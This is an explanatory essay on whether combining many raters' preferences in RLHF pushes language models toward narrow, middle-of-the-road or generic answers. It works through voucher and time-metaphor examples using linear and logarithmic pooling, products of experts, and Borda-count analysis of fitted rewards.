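# Does aggregating diverse preferences push language models toward bland consensus outputs?

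## Three meanings of "bland", and how preferences are combined

A language model assigns probabilities to the possible continuations of a text and writes by drawing from them. Developers first train it to predict ordinary writing, then turn it into an assistant, largely by asking people to compare its answers and adjusting it towards the ones they prefer. These people disagree about politics, religion and what makes a good poem, but developers use all their judgements to train a single model. Critics often call the answers of such models uniform, cautious or middle-of-the-road. An obvious possible explanation is that combining many preferences leaves only what nobody objects to.

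In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked 7,434 people in the United States to rate AI answers on 20 disputed issues, including school vouchers, which are public grants that parents can spend on private or religious schools. On a scale from 0 to 1, averaged over all the issues, conservatives rated conservative, liberal and balanced answers 0.74, 0.47 and 0.68, respectively. Liberals rated them 0.48, 0.75 and 0.69. Both groups therefore rated balanced answers about 0.06 lower than their own side's answers and about 0.2 higher than the other side's. One participant still objected to the balanced voucher answer, writing, "There is no place for school vouchers, period."

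The balanced answer in that study takes no position. It has one short paragraph for each side and a closing sentence about trade-offs. A compromise would instead propose something like vouchers only for families below an income limit, but Stray and colleagues did not test one. Suppose there are two equally large camps of raters and three possible answers: vouchers for every family, vouchers for low-income families only, and no vouchers.

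### Narrow, middle and generic

Somebody who calls a model's answers bland may be making any of three complaints.

One meaning of "bland" is that the answers are narrow, so asking again gets much the same answer. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang and colleagues had 25 models each write 50 answers to open-ended requests, and looked at the 50 most similar answers to each request. Those 50 came from about eight models on average, whereas they would all have come from one if every model had its own ideas. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, collected 750 metaphors for time from 15 models and found a river in 80.5% of them. They accept that the answers are concentrated but doubt that anyone has shown how much of this is specific to machines. Jiang and colleagues compared answers to the same prompt with answers to unrelated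 prompts, which is an easy test to pass, and collected no human answers for comparison. When Schaeffer and colleagues paired same-prompt answers that expressed different ideas, 20% to 32% of the pairs still counted as near-duplicates under the threshold Jiang and colleagues had used. The original pairs met that threshold two to three times as often, so some of the effect remains.

Another complaint is that the answers take a position between opposing camps. Anthropic considered training its Claude models to hold "middle" views, such as political centrism or a blend of moral theories. *Claude's Character* (2024) rejects this option on the ground that a centrist model still has a single political and moral view.

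The third meaning is that the answers are generic, or conventional and unspecific. In *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025) asked 19 experts what makes text "slop" and sorted their replies into categories, including low information density, irrelevance, repetition, stock sentence patterns and an ill-fitting tone. Three copy-editors who applied the scheme often marked the same passages, but their agreement on whether a whole text was slop was hardly better than chance, which makes genericness the hardest of the three properties to measure. They also marked passages in articles written by people, so generic writing doesn't show that a machine wrote the text.

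Blandness can also arise without pooled ratings. Li, Galley and colleagues (2015) reported in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models* that conversation models tended to reply "I don't know" to almost anything. Those models had learned only to predict likely replies, using conversations from many speakers but no ratings of their answers.

The voucher question shows how the complaints differ. A model that always returns the same argument for giving vouchers to every family is as narrow as possible, but its position is far from the middle. A model that writes a new paragraph each time, but always says that education funding is complex and families have many views, varies its wording and conveys nothing. A detailed case for an income limit, with a threshold and a cost, takes a middle position without being generic.

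### Policies and entropy

Narrowness is the easiest of the three to put into numbers. A *policy* is the set of probabilities that a model gives to the possible answers to a prompt; π(y) stands for the probability of answer y. The *entropy* of a policy measures how spread out those probabilities are:

H(π) = −Σ π(y) ln π(y)

If two possible answers each have probability 0.5, the entropy is ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. It falls to 0.33 when the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, to 0.06 when they are 0.99 and 0.01, and to zero when one answer has all the probability. The exponential of the entropy gives an effective number of answers, which is 2 in the first case, then about 1.4, 1.06 and 1. Schaeffer and colleagues found an effective number of 1.86 among the 617 time metaphors that committed to a single comparison. The river accounted for 85.1% of these, and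 various rare alternatives made up the rest. The effective number should therefore be reported with the shares, because 1.86 alone could be mistaken for two ideas of similar strength.

Entropy also depends on what counts as one answer. The evasive voucher model above has high entropy if every rewording counts as a new answer, but close to zero if answers with the same content count as one. Entropy also can't be used to test the other two complaints, because a policy split evenly between full vouchers and no vouchers has the same entropy as one split evenly between two vague paragraphs.

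### From comparisons to a policy

The usual method for turning judgements into a policy is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Developers start with a *base model*, which only predicts text, and usually give it some supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which is further training on example answers. Raters then see a prompt with two answers and pick the better one. From these comparisons the developers fit a *reward model*, which gives each answer one score r(y), under the assumption that

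P(a rater prefers y to y′) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(y) − r(y′))))

Equal scores predict an even split, and a lead of one point predicts that 73% of choices go to the higher-scoring answer. The two voucher camps split 50–50 because everyone in one prefers full vouchers to none and everyone in the other prefers the reverse. Raters who did not care either way would also split 50–50. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that one comparison per rater cannot distinguish the two populations.

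In the last step the developers adjust the policy to earn a high reward without straying far from its starting point π₀. They maximize

average reward − β · KL(π‖π₀), where KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(y) ln(π(y)/π₀(y))

The second term, the *KL penalty*, grows as the new policy departs from the old one, and β sets its price. (Halpern and colleagues use the letter β for the reciprocal of this price.) The best possible solution has a simple form:

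π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

The ideal solution multiplies each answer's starting probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the answer's reward. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular alternative, has the same ideal solution but trains on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

Suppose two answers start out equally likely and one has a reward one point higher. With β = 1, the policy moves to 73% and 27%. With β = 0.1, the higher-reward answer gets more than 99.99%. This calculation doesn't depend on how many people's preferences the reward combines, so a reward fitted to one person's ratings would narrow the policy just as much. Any claim that pooling preferences makes models narrow has to account for this effect first.

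### Three rules for combining policies

If each camp has its own policy, π₁ and π₂, the two can be combined into one using either of two classic rules that statisticians developed for merging forecasts, or a closely related rule from machine learning. The weights w₁ and w₂ are non-negative and sum to one, and Z is the number that makes the resulting probabilities sum to one.

A **linear pool** takes the weighted average of the members' probabilities, π(y) = w₁π₁(y) + w₂π₂(y). This is equivalent to picking one member at random, in proportion to the weights, and letting that member answer.

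A **logarithmic pool** takes a weighted geometric mean of the members' distributions, π(y) = π₁(y)^w₁ · π₂(y)^w₂ / Z. If any member with positive weight gives an answer zero probability, the pool does too.

A **product of experts** multiplies the policies' probabilities, each with an exponent of 1, and normalizes the result. With two policies, this gives π(y) = π₁(y) · π₂(y) / Z, which equals the evenly weighted logarithmic pool squared and rescaled.

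To illustrate the difference with invented numbers, suppose each camp puts 70% on its favourite answer, 28% on the income limit and 2% on the answer it opposes.

| Policy | Vouchers for all | Low-income only | No vouchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camp in favour | 70% | 28% | 2% |
| Camp against | 2% | 28% | 70% |
| Linear pool, equal weights | 36% | 28% | 36% |
| Logarithmic pool, equal weights | 23% | 54% | 23% |
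| Product of experts | 13% | 74% | 13% |

The compromise is neither camp's first choice. Averaging the camps' probabilities leaves the compromise's probability unchanged, but multiplying them makes it the most likely answer. This is the mathematical version of the suspicion that aggregation favours bland answers, though the result depends on the camps' probabilities. If both camps had put 90% on their favourite and 5% on each of the other answers, the logarithmic pool would have given the compromise only about 11%.

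Multiplication is well regarded as a way to combine forecasts. Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, explains why with an example in which a monster is under one of three beds. One expert has looked under the first bed and found nothing, another has done the same with the second, and each divides nearly all the probability between the two beds they haven't checked. The linear pool gives the third bed about 50%. The logarithmic pool gives it about 95%, which is better because each low probability reflects something an expert saw. Neyman also describes using weights that sum to more than one, which sharpens the result further and helps when the experts have separate evidence. But a camp that gives an answer 2% because it dislikes the answer has no such evidence against it, so the argument for multiplying forecasts doesn't carry over to preferences without some further reason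 to treat an objection as decisive.

### Where the combining happens

Developers rarely sit down with two policies and a formula. The combining can happen at several points, sometimes without anyone having chosen a rule.

It can happen in the ratings, before any training. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 20 Malaysian participants judge three answers to each of 107 prompts, with three people per prompt, and let them accept as many answers as they liked. On 85 prompts (79%), at least two answers won a majority. They illustrate this with the date of Malaysia's independence, which is 1957 for Malaya and 1963 for the federation that includes Sabah and Sarawak. The 79% is close to what chance would produce, given how lenient the raters were. Participants accepted 65% of all the answers they saw, and accepting answers at random at that rate would have produced the same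 pattern on about 80% of prompts. Whatever the reason for this leniency, keeping a single winner on those 85 prompts would discard at least one other answer that most raters accepted.

Preferences can also be combined in the reward. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, observe that fitting one reward model to diverse raters already aggregates their preferences, and does so opaquely, because the method assumes a single true reward and treats disagreement as noise. Averaging rewards is directly linked to multiplying policies. If each person's reward were known and a developer averaged these rewards, the ideal policy would be exactly the logarithmic pool of the policies trained on each person separately, from the same starting model and with the same β, because the exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials.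 This is only a first approximation for real reward models, which learn from pooled comparisons and don't average known rewards.

Preferences can also be combined by merging finished models. An engineer can do this by adding or averaging the models' logits, the raw scores a model computes for each possible next word before converting them to probabilities. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Kondor and Ngo, 2025) treats all such additive schemes as logarithmic pooling. More precisely, a weighted average of the logits gives the logarithmic pool for the next word, and a plain sum gives the product of experts.

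A system can also combine preferences in the text itself, by reading a group's opinions and drafting one statement for the members to endorse. This requires no formula. The draft might propose the income limit, present the case for each side, or say just that good schools are important, and only the first is a middle position.

Experiments need to test which kind of blandness, if any, comes from combining preferences and would not come from training on one person's preferences. In the voucher case, an experimenter would train one model on both camps' ratings and others on single raters' ratings, with the same base model, β and number of comparisons. The experimenter could measure narrowing by the entropy over the content of the answers, a pull to the middle by the probability of the income limit, and emptier prose by measures of the kind that Shaib and colleagues propose. The result for narrowing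 depends on the baseline. A pooled model may be no narrower than a typical single-rater model and yet much narrower than all the single-rater models taken together, because their answers differ from one another.

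## What multiplying policies does to the spread of answers

A logarithmic pool of two policies can have less entropy than either policy, more than either policy but less than the linear pool, or more than the linear pool. The linear pool keeps every answer that either policy would give. Three small examples with invented numbers show what determines which of these happens. Each pool weights its two policies equally.

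### Flexible camps, entrenched camps and a shared metaphor

Suppose supporters of vouchers give 70% to vouchers for every family, 29% to vouchers for low-income families and 1% to no vouchers. Opponents give the same three options 1%, 29% and 70%.

| Policy | Vouchers for all | Low-income only | No vouchers | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camp in favour | 70% | 29% | 1% | 0.65 |
| Camp against | 1% | 29% | 70% | 0.65 |
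| Linear pool | 35.5% | 29% | 35.5% | 1.09 |
| Logarithmic pool | 18% | 63% | 18% | 0.91 |
| Product of experts | 7% | 86% | 7% | 0.51 |

The logarithmic pool more than doubles the probability of the compromise, but it is still more varied than either camp. Its effective number of answers is 2.5, compared with 1.9 for one camp and 3.0 for the linear pool. Only the plain product is less varied than a single camp. A researcher would therefore report that pooling increased variety if they compared the pooled model with one camp's model, but that it reduced variety if they compared it with both camps' models together.

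The compromise gains probability because the camps agree on how likely it is. The geometric mean of 0.70 and 0.01 is 0.084, so before normalization each outer answer has 0.084 and the compromise has 0.29. These add up to 0.457, the Z in the formula, and dividing by Z multiplies each by 2.2. Z can't exceed 1 when the weights sum to one, because a geometric mean never exceeds the arithmetic mean of the same numbers. Logarithmic pooling therefore never lowers the probability of an answer if all members give it the same probability, and raises it most when they disagree most about everything else.

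A large rise from a low starting point can still leave a low probability. Suppose the camps are entrenched, with 98% on the favourite and 1% on each of the other answers. Z is now 0.208, so the compromise rises almost fivefold, but only from 1% to 4.8%. The logarithmic pool has an entropy of 0.85, more than the linear pool's 0.74, because the extra probability went to the rarest answer. Multiplying therefore does not always cut variety, even compared with the linear pool. For mirror-image camps like these, the compromise becomes the most likely answer only if each camp gives it a probability above the geometric mean of the probabilities it gives the other two answers. That threshold is about 8% for the flexible camps, who give the compromise 29%, and about 10% for the entrenched ones, who give it 1%.

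Multiplying can also narrow the spread much more severely, even when the models don't hold opposing positions. Suppose two models each write metaphors for time. Both compare time to a river in 30% of their answers. Each also has ten metaphors of its own, with a probability of about 7% apiece, and gives 0.001% to each of the other model's ten. Either model alone has an entropy of 2.22, or about nine effective answers. The linear pool has an entropy of 2.71, or about fifteen effective answers. In the logarithmic pool, the river gets 95% and the entropy falls to 0.37, or about 1.4 effective answers. The river dominates because it is the only metaphor both models use often, not because it is a midpoint between their preferences.

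The result also depends on what counts as one answer. Suppose all twenty private answers are differently worded comparisons of time to a thief. Then the two models agree completely about content, with 30% rivers and 70% thieves, and a logarithmic pool over content returns the same percentages. A logarithmic pool over exact sentences still gives 95% to the river, because the models word the thief comparison differently. The linear pool gives 30% and 70% either way. In *Graphical Representations of Consensus Belief*, Pennock and Wellman (1999) list this consistency among the properties one might want from a pool, meaning that adding up the probabilities of several outcomes before pooling should give the same result as adding them up afterwards. They cite a proof that only linear pools have this property and also leave the members' probabilities unchanged when they all agree.

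### The veto effect

The river's 95% comes almost entirely from the very small probabilities that each model assigns to the other's metaphors. Raising these probabilities, and lowering those of each model's own ten metaphors to compensate, changes the pool considerably. The last column shows how much each model gains from joining the pool, using a measure explained below.

| Probability of each of the other model's metaphors | River in the logarithmic pool | Entropy of each model | Entropy of the pool | Gain for each model |
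|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 38% | 2.51 | 2.52 | −0.25 |
| 0.1% | 64% | 2.28 | 1.72 | −0.21 |
| 0.01% | 85% | 2.23 | 0.87 | +0.32 |
| 0.001% | 95% | 2.22 | 0.37 | +0.71 |

A reader of the two models' answers would hardly notice the difference between the rows, yet across them the pool goes from about as varied as its members to almost always giving the same answer. At 1%, one answer in ten comes from the other model's list, and at 0.1% one in a hundred does. A reader would need thousands of answers to tell the models in the 0.01% row from those in the 0.001% row.

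When predictors are combined by multiplying their probabilities, one predictor's low probability is enough to make the combined probability low, which is not so when averaging. Statisticians call this a veto, a term that *Generalized Product of Experts* introduces for a method of merging several predictors. Neyman and Roughgarden (2022), in *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses*, give a case with two outcomes in which one forecaster gives an outcome 0.1% and another gives it 50%. The linear pool gives it about 25%, and the logarithmic pool about 3%. If one forecaster gives an outcome exactly zero, the logarithmic pool also gives it zero, whatever the others think.

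No member can protect an answer as strongly as it can veto one. Raising a probability from 70% to the maximum of 100% multiplies it by about 1.4, while lowering it from 1% to 0.001% divides it by a thousand, and it could go lower still. *Products of Weighted Logic Programs* (2010) describes the top answer in a product as the one "least objectionable to all experts", which is close to the popular suspicion about bland models. But strong support from one member can outweigh a fairly strong objection from another, as long as the objecting member's probability is well above zero. If one member halves an answer's probability and another doubles it, the two changes cancel. For example, when the policies (80%, 19%, 1%) and (6%, 19%, 75%) are combined, the logarithmic pool gives about 44% to the first answer and only 38% to the second, which both members rate at 19%.

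Neyman and Roughgarden defend the veto for forecasters who are *calibrated*, meaning that events they give a 10% chance happen 10% of the time. A calibrated forecaster who gives an outcome 0.1% must have strong evidence against it. They show that without calibration, a system that learns how much weight to give each forecaster can lose so much when an outcome with a single tiny forecast occurs that later success never makes up for it. Preferences can't be checked against outcomes. A policy may give an answer 0.001% because somebody finds it repugnant or because the wording is unusual, and the pool treats both cases the same way.

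### Exponents that sum to more than one

The plain product put 86% on the income limit, against 63% for the logarithmic pool. The difference comes from squaring the logarithmic pool, not from the camps' disagreement. Squaring keeps the answers in the same order but widens the gaps between them, which helps whichever answer was already ahead. For the entrenched camps, the compromise was not ahead, and the product gave it 0.5%, less than either camp did.

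Pooling two members with identical policies isolates the effect of multiplying, because they have no differences to compromise on. If both have the policy (70%, 29%, 1%), the logarithmic pool returns that policy unchanged. The product gives about 85%, 15% and 0.02%, and the entropy falls from 0.65 to 0.42. Squaring a single camp's policy would give the same result. In the flexible voucher case, switching from the linear to the logarithmic pool lowers the entropy by 0.18, and switching from the logarithmic pool to the product lowers it by another 0.40. More than two-thirds of the total fall therefore comes from the product's larger exponents.

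*Generalized Product of Experts* shows that multiplying bell curves adds their precisions, where precision is one divided by the variance. If the exponents sum to one, as in a logarithmic pool, the precisions are averaged instead. Suppose one group's ideal income limit for vouchers is centred on $40,000 and another's on $80,000, each with a standard deviation of $10,000. The logarithmic pool is centred on $60,000 and keeps the standard deviation of $10,000. The product has the same centre but is narrower, with a standard deviation of about $7,100. *When Gaussian Process Meets Big Data* (2018), a review of methods for splitting large prediction problems among several models, gives an example in which the plain product of six models made a poor prediction with far too much confidence.

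The right exponents for combining forecasts depend on whether the forecasters share evidence. *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) gives examples of both cases. In one, two models start from even odds and each report an 80% chance. If their evidence is separate, the correct combined figure is 94%, which exponents of 1 produce. If they saw the same evidence, the correct figure is still 80%, which exponents of one half produce. In another example, two test runs of a model record 12 and 18 failures, each in 20 tasks, and each run yields a probability distribution over the true failure rate. Multiplying the distributions gives the same result as observing 30 failures in 40 tasks, which is correct if the runs used different tasks. Taking their geometric mean is equivalent to observing 15 failures in 20, which avoids counting tasks twice if the runs used the same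 ones.

Other statisticians reach the same conclusion in different ways. *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012) derives weights from the correlation between experts. Independent experts each keep their full weight, while perfectly redundant experts share the weight of one, so adding more of them changes nothing. In *Composite Bayesian inference*, Roche (2019) describes exponents that sum to one as conservative and says that exponents of 1 each risk over-confidence.

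The extra sharpening is hard to justify for preferences. Two pieces of evidence that point the same way warrant more confidence than one, but two people who each want a voucher scheme to appear in seven answers out of ten don't together want it in eight and a half. The exception is when each policy is only a noisy estimate of what somebody wants, because several noisy estimates of *the same* preference are better evidence than one. This supports sharpening within a camp, but not when pooling camps that really disagree.

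### What each pool minimizes

Each pool is the best available summary of its members under one definition of distance. The definitions use the KL divergence, the same quantity that measures a model's departure from its starting policy in RLHF. It depends on the order of its arguments. Lee and colleagues prove that

- the logarithmic pool minimizes Σ wᵢ KL(P‖Pᵢ), and
- the linear pool minimizes Σ wᵢ KL(Pᵢ‖P),

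where P is the pool and Pᵢ is member i's policy. They call the upper version "forward" and the lower one "reverse", which is the opposite of common usage in machine learning, so it is safer to write out the order. Pettigrew (2018), in *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree*, obtains the same pair of results for a generalized KL divergence, apart from the rescaling step, and shows that squared distance also leads to the linear pool.

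KL(P‖Pᵢ) averages over the pool's answers. It is large when the pool often gives answers that are nearly impossible under member i, so minimizing it excludes answers that even one member almost never gives. KL(Pᵢ‖P) averages over the member's answers. It is large when the pool almost never gives an answer that the member often gives, so minimizing it includes each member's common answers. With the time metaphors at 0.001%, the logarithmic pool scores 1.15 on the first measure and the linear pool scores 2.61. On the second, the logarithmic pool scores 1.95 and the linear pool scores 0.48.

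Which error is worse is not a purely mathematical question. In *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, Dietrich and List (2014) distinguish between procedural reasons for a pooling rule, which concern fair representation of the members, and epistemic reasons, which concern tracking the truth. They argue that procedural reasons can support linear pooling, while epistemic reasons support geometric averaging when the members share their information and multiplication when each has private information. Linear pooling has the procedural advantage that the group's probability for an answer depends only on the members' probabilities for that answer. The logarithmic pool lacks this property, which is how the income limit could reach 63% when both camps had given it 29%. Elkin and Pettigrew (2025), in their survey *Opinion Pooling*, also conclude that no single rule suits every purpose. These works deal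 with opinions about facts. But if the aim is to represent people who want different things, the procedural reasons seem more relevant, and they don't favour multiplying.

### When every member gains

Lee and colleagues offer an argument for multiplying that doesn't depend on evidence. They define the value of an answer o to member i as ln Pᵢ(o), the logarithm of the probability that the member's own policy gives it. The member's gain from joining a pool is the average value of the pool's answers minus the average value of the answers it would have given alone. With E for the average under the policy in the subscript,

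gainᵢ = E_P[ln Pᵢ] − E_Pᵢ[ln Pᵢ] = H(Pᵢ) − H(P) − KL(P‖Pᵢ)

We get the right-hand expression from the middle one by writing ln Pᵢ as ln P − ln(P/Pᵢ). Under the pool, the average of ln P is −H(P) and the average of ln(P/Pᵢ) is KL(P‖Pᵢ). Under the member's own policy, the average of ln Pᵢ is −H(Pᵢ).

They then prove that linear pooling can't benefit some members without harming others. A mixture of different policies always has more entropy than its members have on average. So when the members' gains are added up using the pool's weights, the entropy terms sum to a negative number, and the KL terms only lower the total further. Because the total is negative, at least one member must lose.

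With only two possible answers, logarithmic pooling also fails to benefit every member. If member i gives the first answer probability xᵢ and the pool gives it x, the member's gain is (x − xᵢ) ln(xᵢ/(1 − xᵢ)), and x always lies between the members' values. Two members on opposite sides of 50% both lose. If they are on the same side, the more moderate one gains and the more extreme one loses. For example, members at 60% and 90% form a pool at 79%, so the first gains 0.08 and the second loses 0.25.

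With three or more possible answers, logarithmic pooling can benefit every member. Lee and colleagues prove this by constructing a case in which all members share a "default" answer. In a version with two members, each assigns about 99% probability to the default, 1% to a private answer and one in a million to the other's private answer. Pooling raises the default's probability to 99.98%, and each member gains about 0.04. Lee and colleagues also prove that for some sets of policies, no positive weights let every member gain, and that members whose policies differ only slightly from the pool can't all gain.

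The KL divergence in the formula for the gain is never negative, so a member's gain can be positive only if H(P) is smaller than H(Pᵢ). All members can therefore gain only if the pool has lower entropy than every one of them, which on this measure makes it less varied than even the least varied member. The time metaphors meet this condition, and each model gains 2.224 − 0.365 − 1.150, or about 0.71.

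But a fall in entropy doesn't guarantee a gain. At 0.1% in the table of metaphors, the pool has less entropy than its members, and both still lose. Each of the flexible voucher camps loses 1.04 from the logarithmic pool, which has more entropy than they do, and 0.76 from the plain product, which has less. Even a model that always proposed the income limit would leave each camp 0.58 worse off. A pool can make the compromise its most likely answer without making anybody better off by Lee and colleagues' measure.

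### Is log-probability a measure of welfare?

All these gains depend on treating ln Pᵢ as member i's utility. Lee and colleagues give two reasons for doing so. First, training a language model increases the log-probability it gives to its training text. Second, softmax, the standard formula for turning utilities into choice probabilities, makes each probability proportional to the exponential of the utility, so an option's utility is its log-probability plus a constant. Averaging the members' utilities then leads to the logarithmic pool, just as averaging rewards does.

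Using a policy to represent a person's preferences distorts their strength. The ideal RLHF policy divides rewards by β, a penalty setting that the developer chooses, so cutting β from 1 to 0.1 would make an objection look ten times as strong even though the ratings were the same. The starting policy adds to the distortion, because an answer that was rare in the training text has a low log-probability even if the raters have nothing against it.

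The measure also gives no credit for variety. Someone whose policy spreads its probability over eleven metaphors might like all of them, or might enjoy not knowing which will come next, but by Lee and colleagues' measure that person would be best off getting the most probable one every time. A member gains from a single fixed answer whenever it gives that answer a probability above one divided by its effective number of answers. For the metaphor models this threshold is about 11%, and they give the river 30%, so a model that always wrote about rivers would leave each of them 1.02 better off, compared with 0.71 for the pool. Lee and colleagues also prove that no member can strictly gain by pooling with a uniform policy, one that gives every answer the same probability. For instance, pooling the policy (70%, 29%, 1%) with a uniform one leaves the member 0.31 worse off, because the pooled answers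 are more varied.

The softmax policy maximizes average utility *plus entropy*, so a member who follows it behaves as though variety had some value. If we add entropy to the average value of the answers, for both the pool and the member's own policy, the member's gain from pooling becomes −KL(P‖Pᵢ), which is zero when the two policies are identical and negative otherwise. By this measure nobody can gain from pooling, and the metaphor models lose 1.15 each, whereas they gained 0.71 each without the entropy term. Whether pooling makes the members better or worse off therefore depends on whether variety counts towards their welfare.

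Even when variety is counted, the policy with 95% rivers is still the best one for the two models together, because the logarithmic pool minimizes the weighted sum of exactly these losses. The other metaphors stay rare because the losses use a logarithmic scale, on which a drop from 1% to 0.001% counts as 6.9 and a drop from 30% to 1% as only 3.4. A person who had never thought of comparing time to a thief would therefore be treated as objecting to the comparison more strongly than to almost anything they had considered and disliked.

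## When training on pooled ratings favours the middle and when it favours the majority

Averaging people's rewards before training amounts to pooling their separate policies logarithmically. If rᵢ(y) is the reward that person i gives answer y, the ideal policy for that person, with the same π₀ and β for everyone, is

πᵢ(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(rᵢ(y)/β)

The logarithmic pool of these policies is then

Π πᵢ(y)^wᵢ ∝ π₀(y)^(Σwᵢ) · exp(Σ wᵢrᵢ(y)/β)

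The weights sum to one, so π₀ appears once and the exponent contains the weighted average of the rewards. The right-hand side is therefore the ideal policy for one model trained on the average reward. A plain product would include π₀ once per person and add up the rewards. If π₀ is uniform, adding n people's rewards is the same as averaging them and dividing β by n. A developer who averages rewards can therefore get the extra sharpening of a product of experts by choosing a small β.

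In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) treat the policy trained on average reward as the right target when one model has to serve people who disagree. Comparisons reveal only the differences between a person's rewards. Adding 10 to all of one camp's rewards would not change that camp's choices, but it could change which answer has the highest minimum reward across the camps, so comparisons can't identify that answer. They prove that, under mild conditions, only weighted sums of rewards avoid this problem, and argue that unequal weights would need a strong justification.

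### What a compromise needs

Suppose supporters of vouchers give a reward of 1 to an answer favouring vouchers for every family, 0.6 to a compromise limiting them to low-income families, and 0 to an answer favouring no vouchers. Opponents give the same answers 0, 0.6 and 1. If the camps are equally large, the average rewards are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.5. A model that starts out equally likely to give each answer will, after training, give the compromise 58% of the time at β = 0.1 and 99% of the time at β = 0.02. If both camps instead rate the compromise 0.4, those shares fall to 16% and 0.3%.

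The compromise therefore wins only if the camps rate it above the average of the two extremes, which means they must prefer being sure of an income limit to a coin toss between vouchers for everyone and no vouchers at all. People who see an income limit as a partial win may well prefer it, but people who think a principle is at stake may not, even if the limit is their second choice.

The ratings that Stray and colleagues collected meet this condition. Conservatives and liberals each rated balanced answers about 0.075 higher than their average rating of the two partisan answers. If these ratings were used directly as rewards, with the two groups weighted equally, the model would give the balanced answer 51% of the time at β = 0.1 and 96% of the time at β = 0.02. But the balanced answers proposed no compromise, so the ratings are better evidence of a pull towards even-handed summaries than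 of a pull towards compromises such as income limits.

The condition is harder to meet when the camps are unequal in size. If a share s of the population supports vouchers for every family, that option's average reward is s, while the compromise's is still 0.6, so the compromise falls behind once supporters exceed 60%. With 65% supporters, the probability of vouchers for every family is 60% at β = 0.1 and 92% at β = 0.02, while the probability of the compromise falls from 37% to 8%.

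The result also depends on the starting model. Suppose the camps are equal again and rate the compromise 0.6, but the starting model proposes it in only 5% of answers and splits the rest evenly between the extremes. At β = 0.1, the compromise rises to 12% of answers, because its higher reward doesn't make up for how rarely the starting model proposes it. At β = 0.02, it rises to 89%. A model can therefore keep giving one-sided answers after training on rewards that favour the middle, if its developer kept it close to a starting model that gave such answers.

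Pooling can make a model's outputs more varied or less varied. At β = 0.1, a model trained only on supporters' rewards would give their favourite 98% and have an entropy of 0.09 nats. The model trained on the average has an entropy of 0.98 nats, which is also higher than the linear pool's 0.77. But pooling can narrow a model when people like many answers and share few of them. For example, two raters might each give a reward of 1 to the river metaphor and to ten metaphors of their own, and 0 to the other rater's ten. With a uniform start and β = 0.1, a model trained on either rater alone would use eleven metaphors about equally often. A model trained on the average would use the river metaphor 88% of the time, and its effective number of metaphors would be only about two.

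### Fitting one reward to everyone's comparisons

Standard RLHF fits a single reward to everyone's comparisons rather than averaging known rewards. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that this reward ranks answers by their *Borda count*, a score from voting theory. Here, that score is the probability that a randomly chosen rater prefers the answer to a randomly chosen alternative.

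The proof, in the short version that Halpern and colleagues give, rests on a property of the best-fitting scores. For each answer, the average win rate that the model predicts must equal the average win rate in the data:

Borda(y) = average over alternatives z of 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(y) − r(z))))

The right-hand side rises with r(y), so answers with higher Borda counts must have higher rewards. The result assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can assign any score to each answer. Real reward models are trained on limited comparisons, are restricted in the scores they can assign, and must also generalize to prompts and answers that no rater saw.

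Comparisons don't show how much people like an answer. If two equal voucher camps have opposite rankings and each rater always picks the answer they rate higher, every pair splits 50–50, whether the camps rate the compromise 0.6 or 0.4. The fitted reward is then the same for all three answers, so training doesn't change the policy. This is an instance of another theorem by Siththaranjan and colleagues, which shows that no method can always recover the ranking by average reward from anonymous comparisons, however many there are.

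The table compares the two procedures for four invented populations, with a uniform starting policy and β = 0.1. Raters always pick the answer they rate higher. The centrists in the last row rate the compromise 1 and both extremes 0, so they choose between the extremes with equal probability.

| Raters | Compromise when training on average reward | Compromise when training on pooled comparisons |
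|---|---|---|
| Equal camps, both rate the compromise 0.6 | 58% | 33% |
| Equal camps, both rate it 0.4 | 16% | 33% |
| 65% supporters, 35% opponents, both rate it 0.6 | 37% | 1.5% |
| 40% supporters, 40% opponents, both rate it 0.1; 20% centrists | 13% | 97% |

The two columns use different reward scales, so the order of the answers matters more than the exact percentages. In the third row, vouchers for every family win 65% of their comparisons against either alternative, and training on the comparisons gives them more than 98%. In the last row, the compromise is the first choice of only one rater in five, and the other four consider it barely better than the worst option. It still wins 60% of its comparisons with each extreme, because the centrists and the opposing camp both prefer it.

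Ratings carry more information about how strongly people prefer an output when raters sometimes choose the one they like less. Suppose people choose with the probabilities that the standard model assumes, and two camps have rewards of (1, 0.6, 0) and (0, 0.6, 1), where the middle value is for the compromise. The compromise's fitted lead is 0.094, close to its true average lead of 0.1. If all rewards are ten times as large, the true lead is 1 but the fitted lead is only 0.03, because raters now almost always choose the output they prefer, so their choices barely distinguish large reward gaps from small ones.

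Shirali and colleagues call one consequence of this "mediocrity promotion". They describe three equally large groups who judge summaries. One gives short, medium and long summaries rewards of 0, 1 and 4, another gives them 4, 1 and 0, and the third gives them 0, 1 and 0. Short and long summaries have a higher average reward than medium ones, 1.33 against 1, but medium ones have the highest Borda count. If raters are as hesitant as the standard model assumes, medium summaries win only 50.3% of their comparisons with short ones. At β = 0.1, the final policy then gives medium summaries a probability of 36%, whereas training on the average reward would give them under 2%. If raters always picked the summary they rated higher, medium ones would win two-thirds of their comparisons and their probability would rise to 99.8%.

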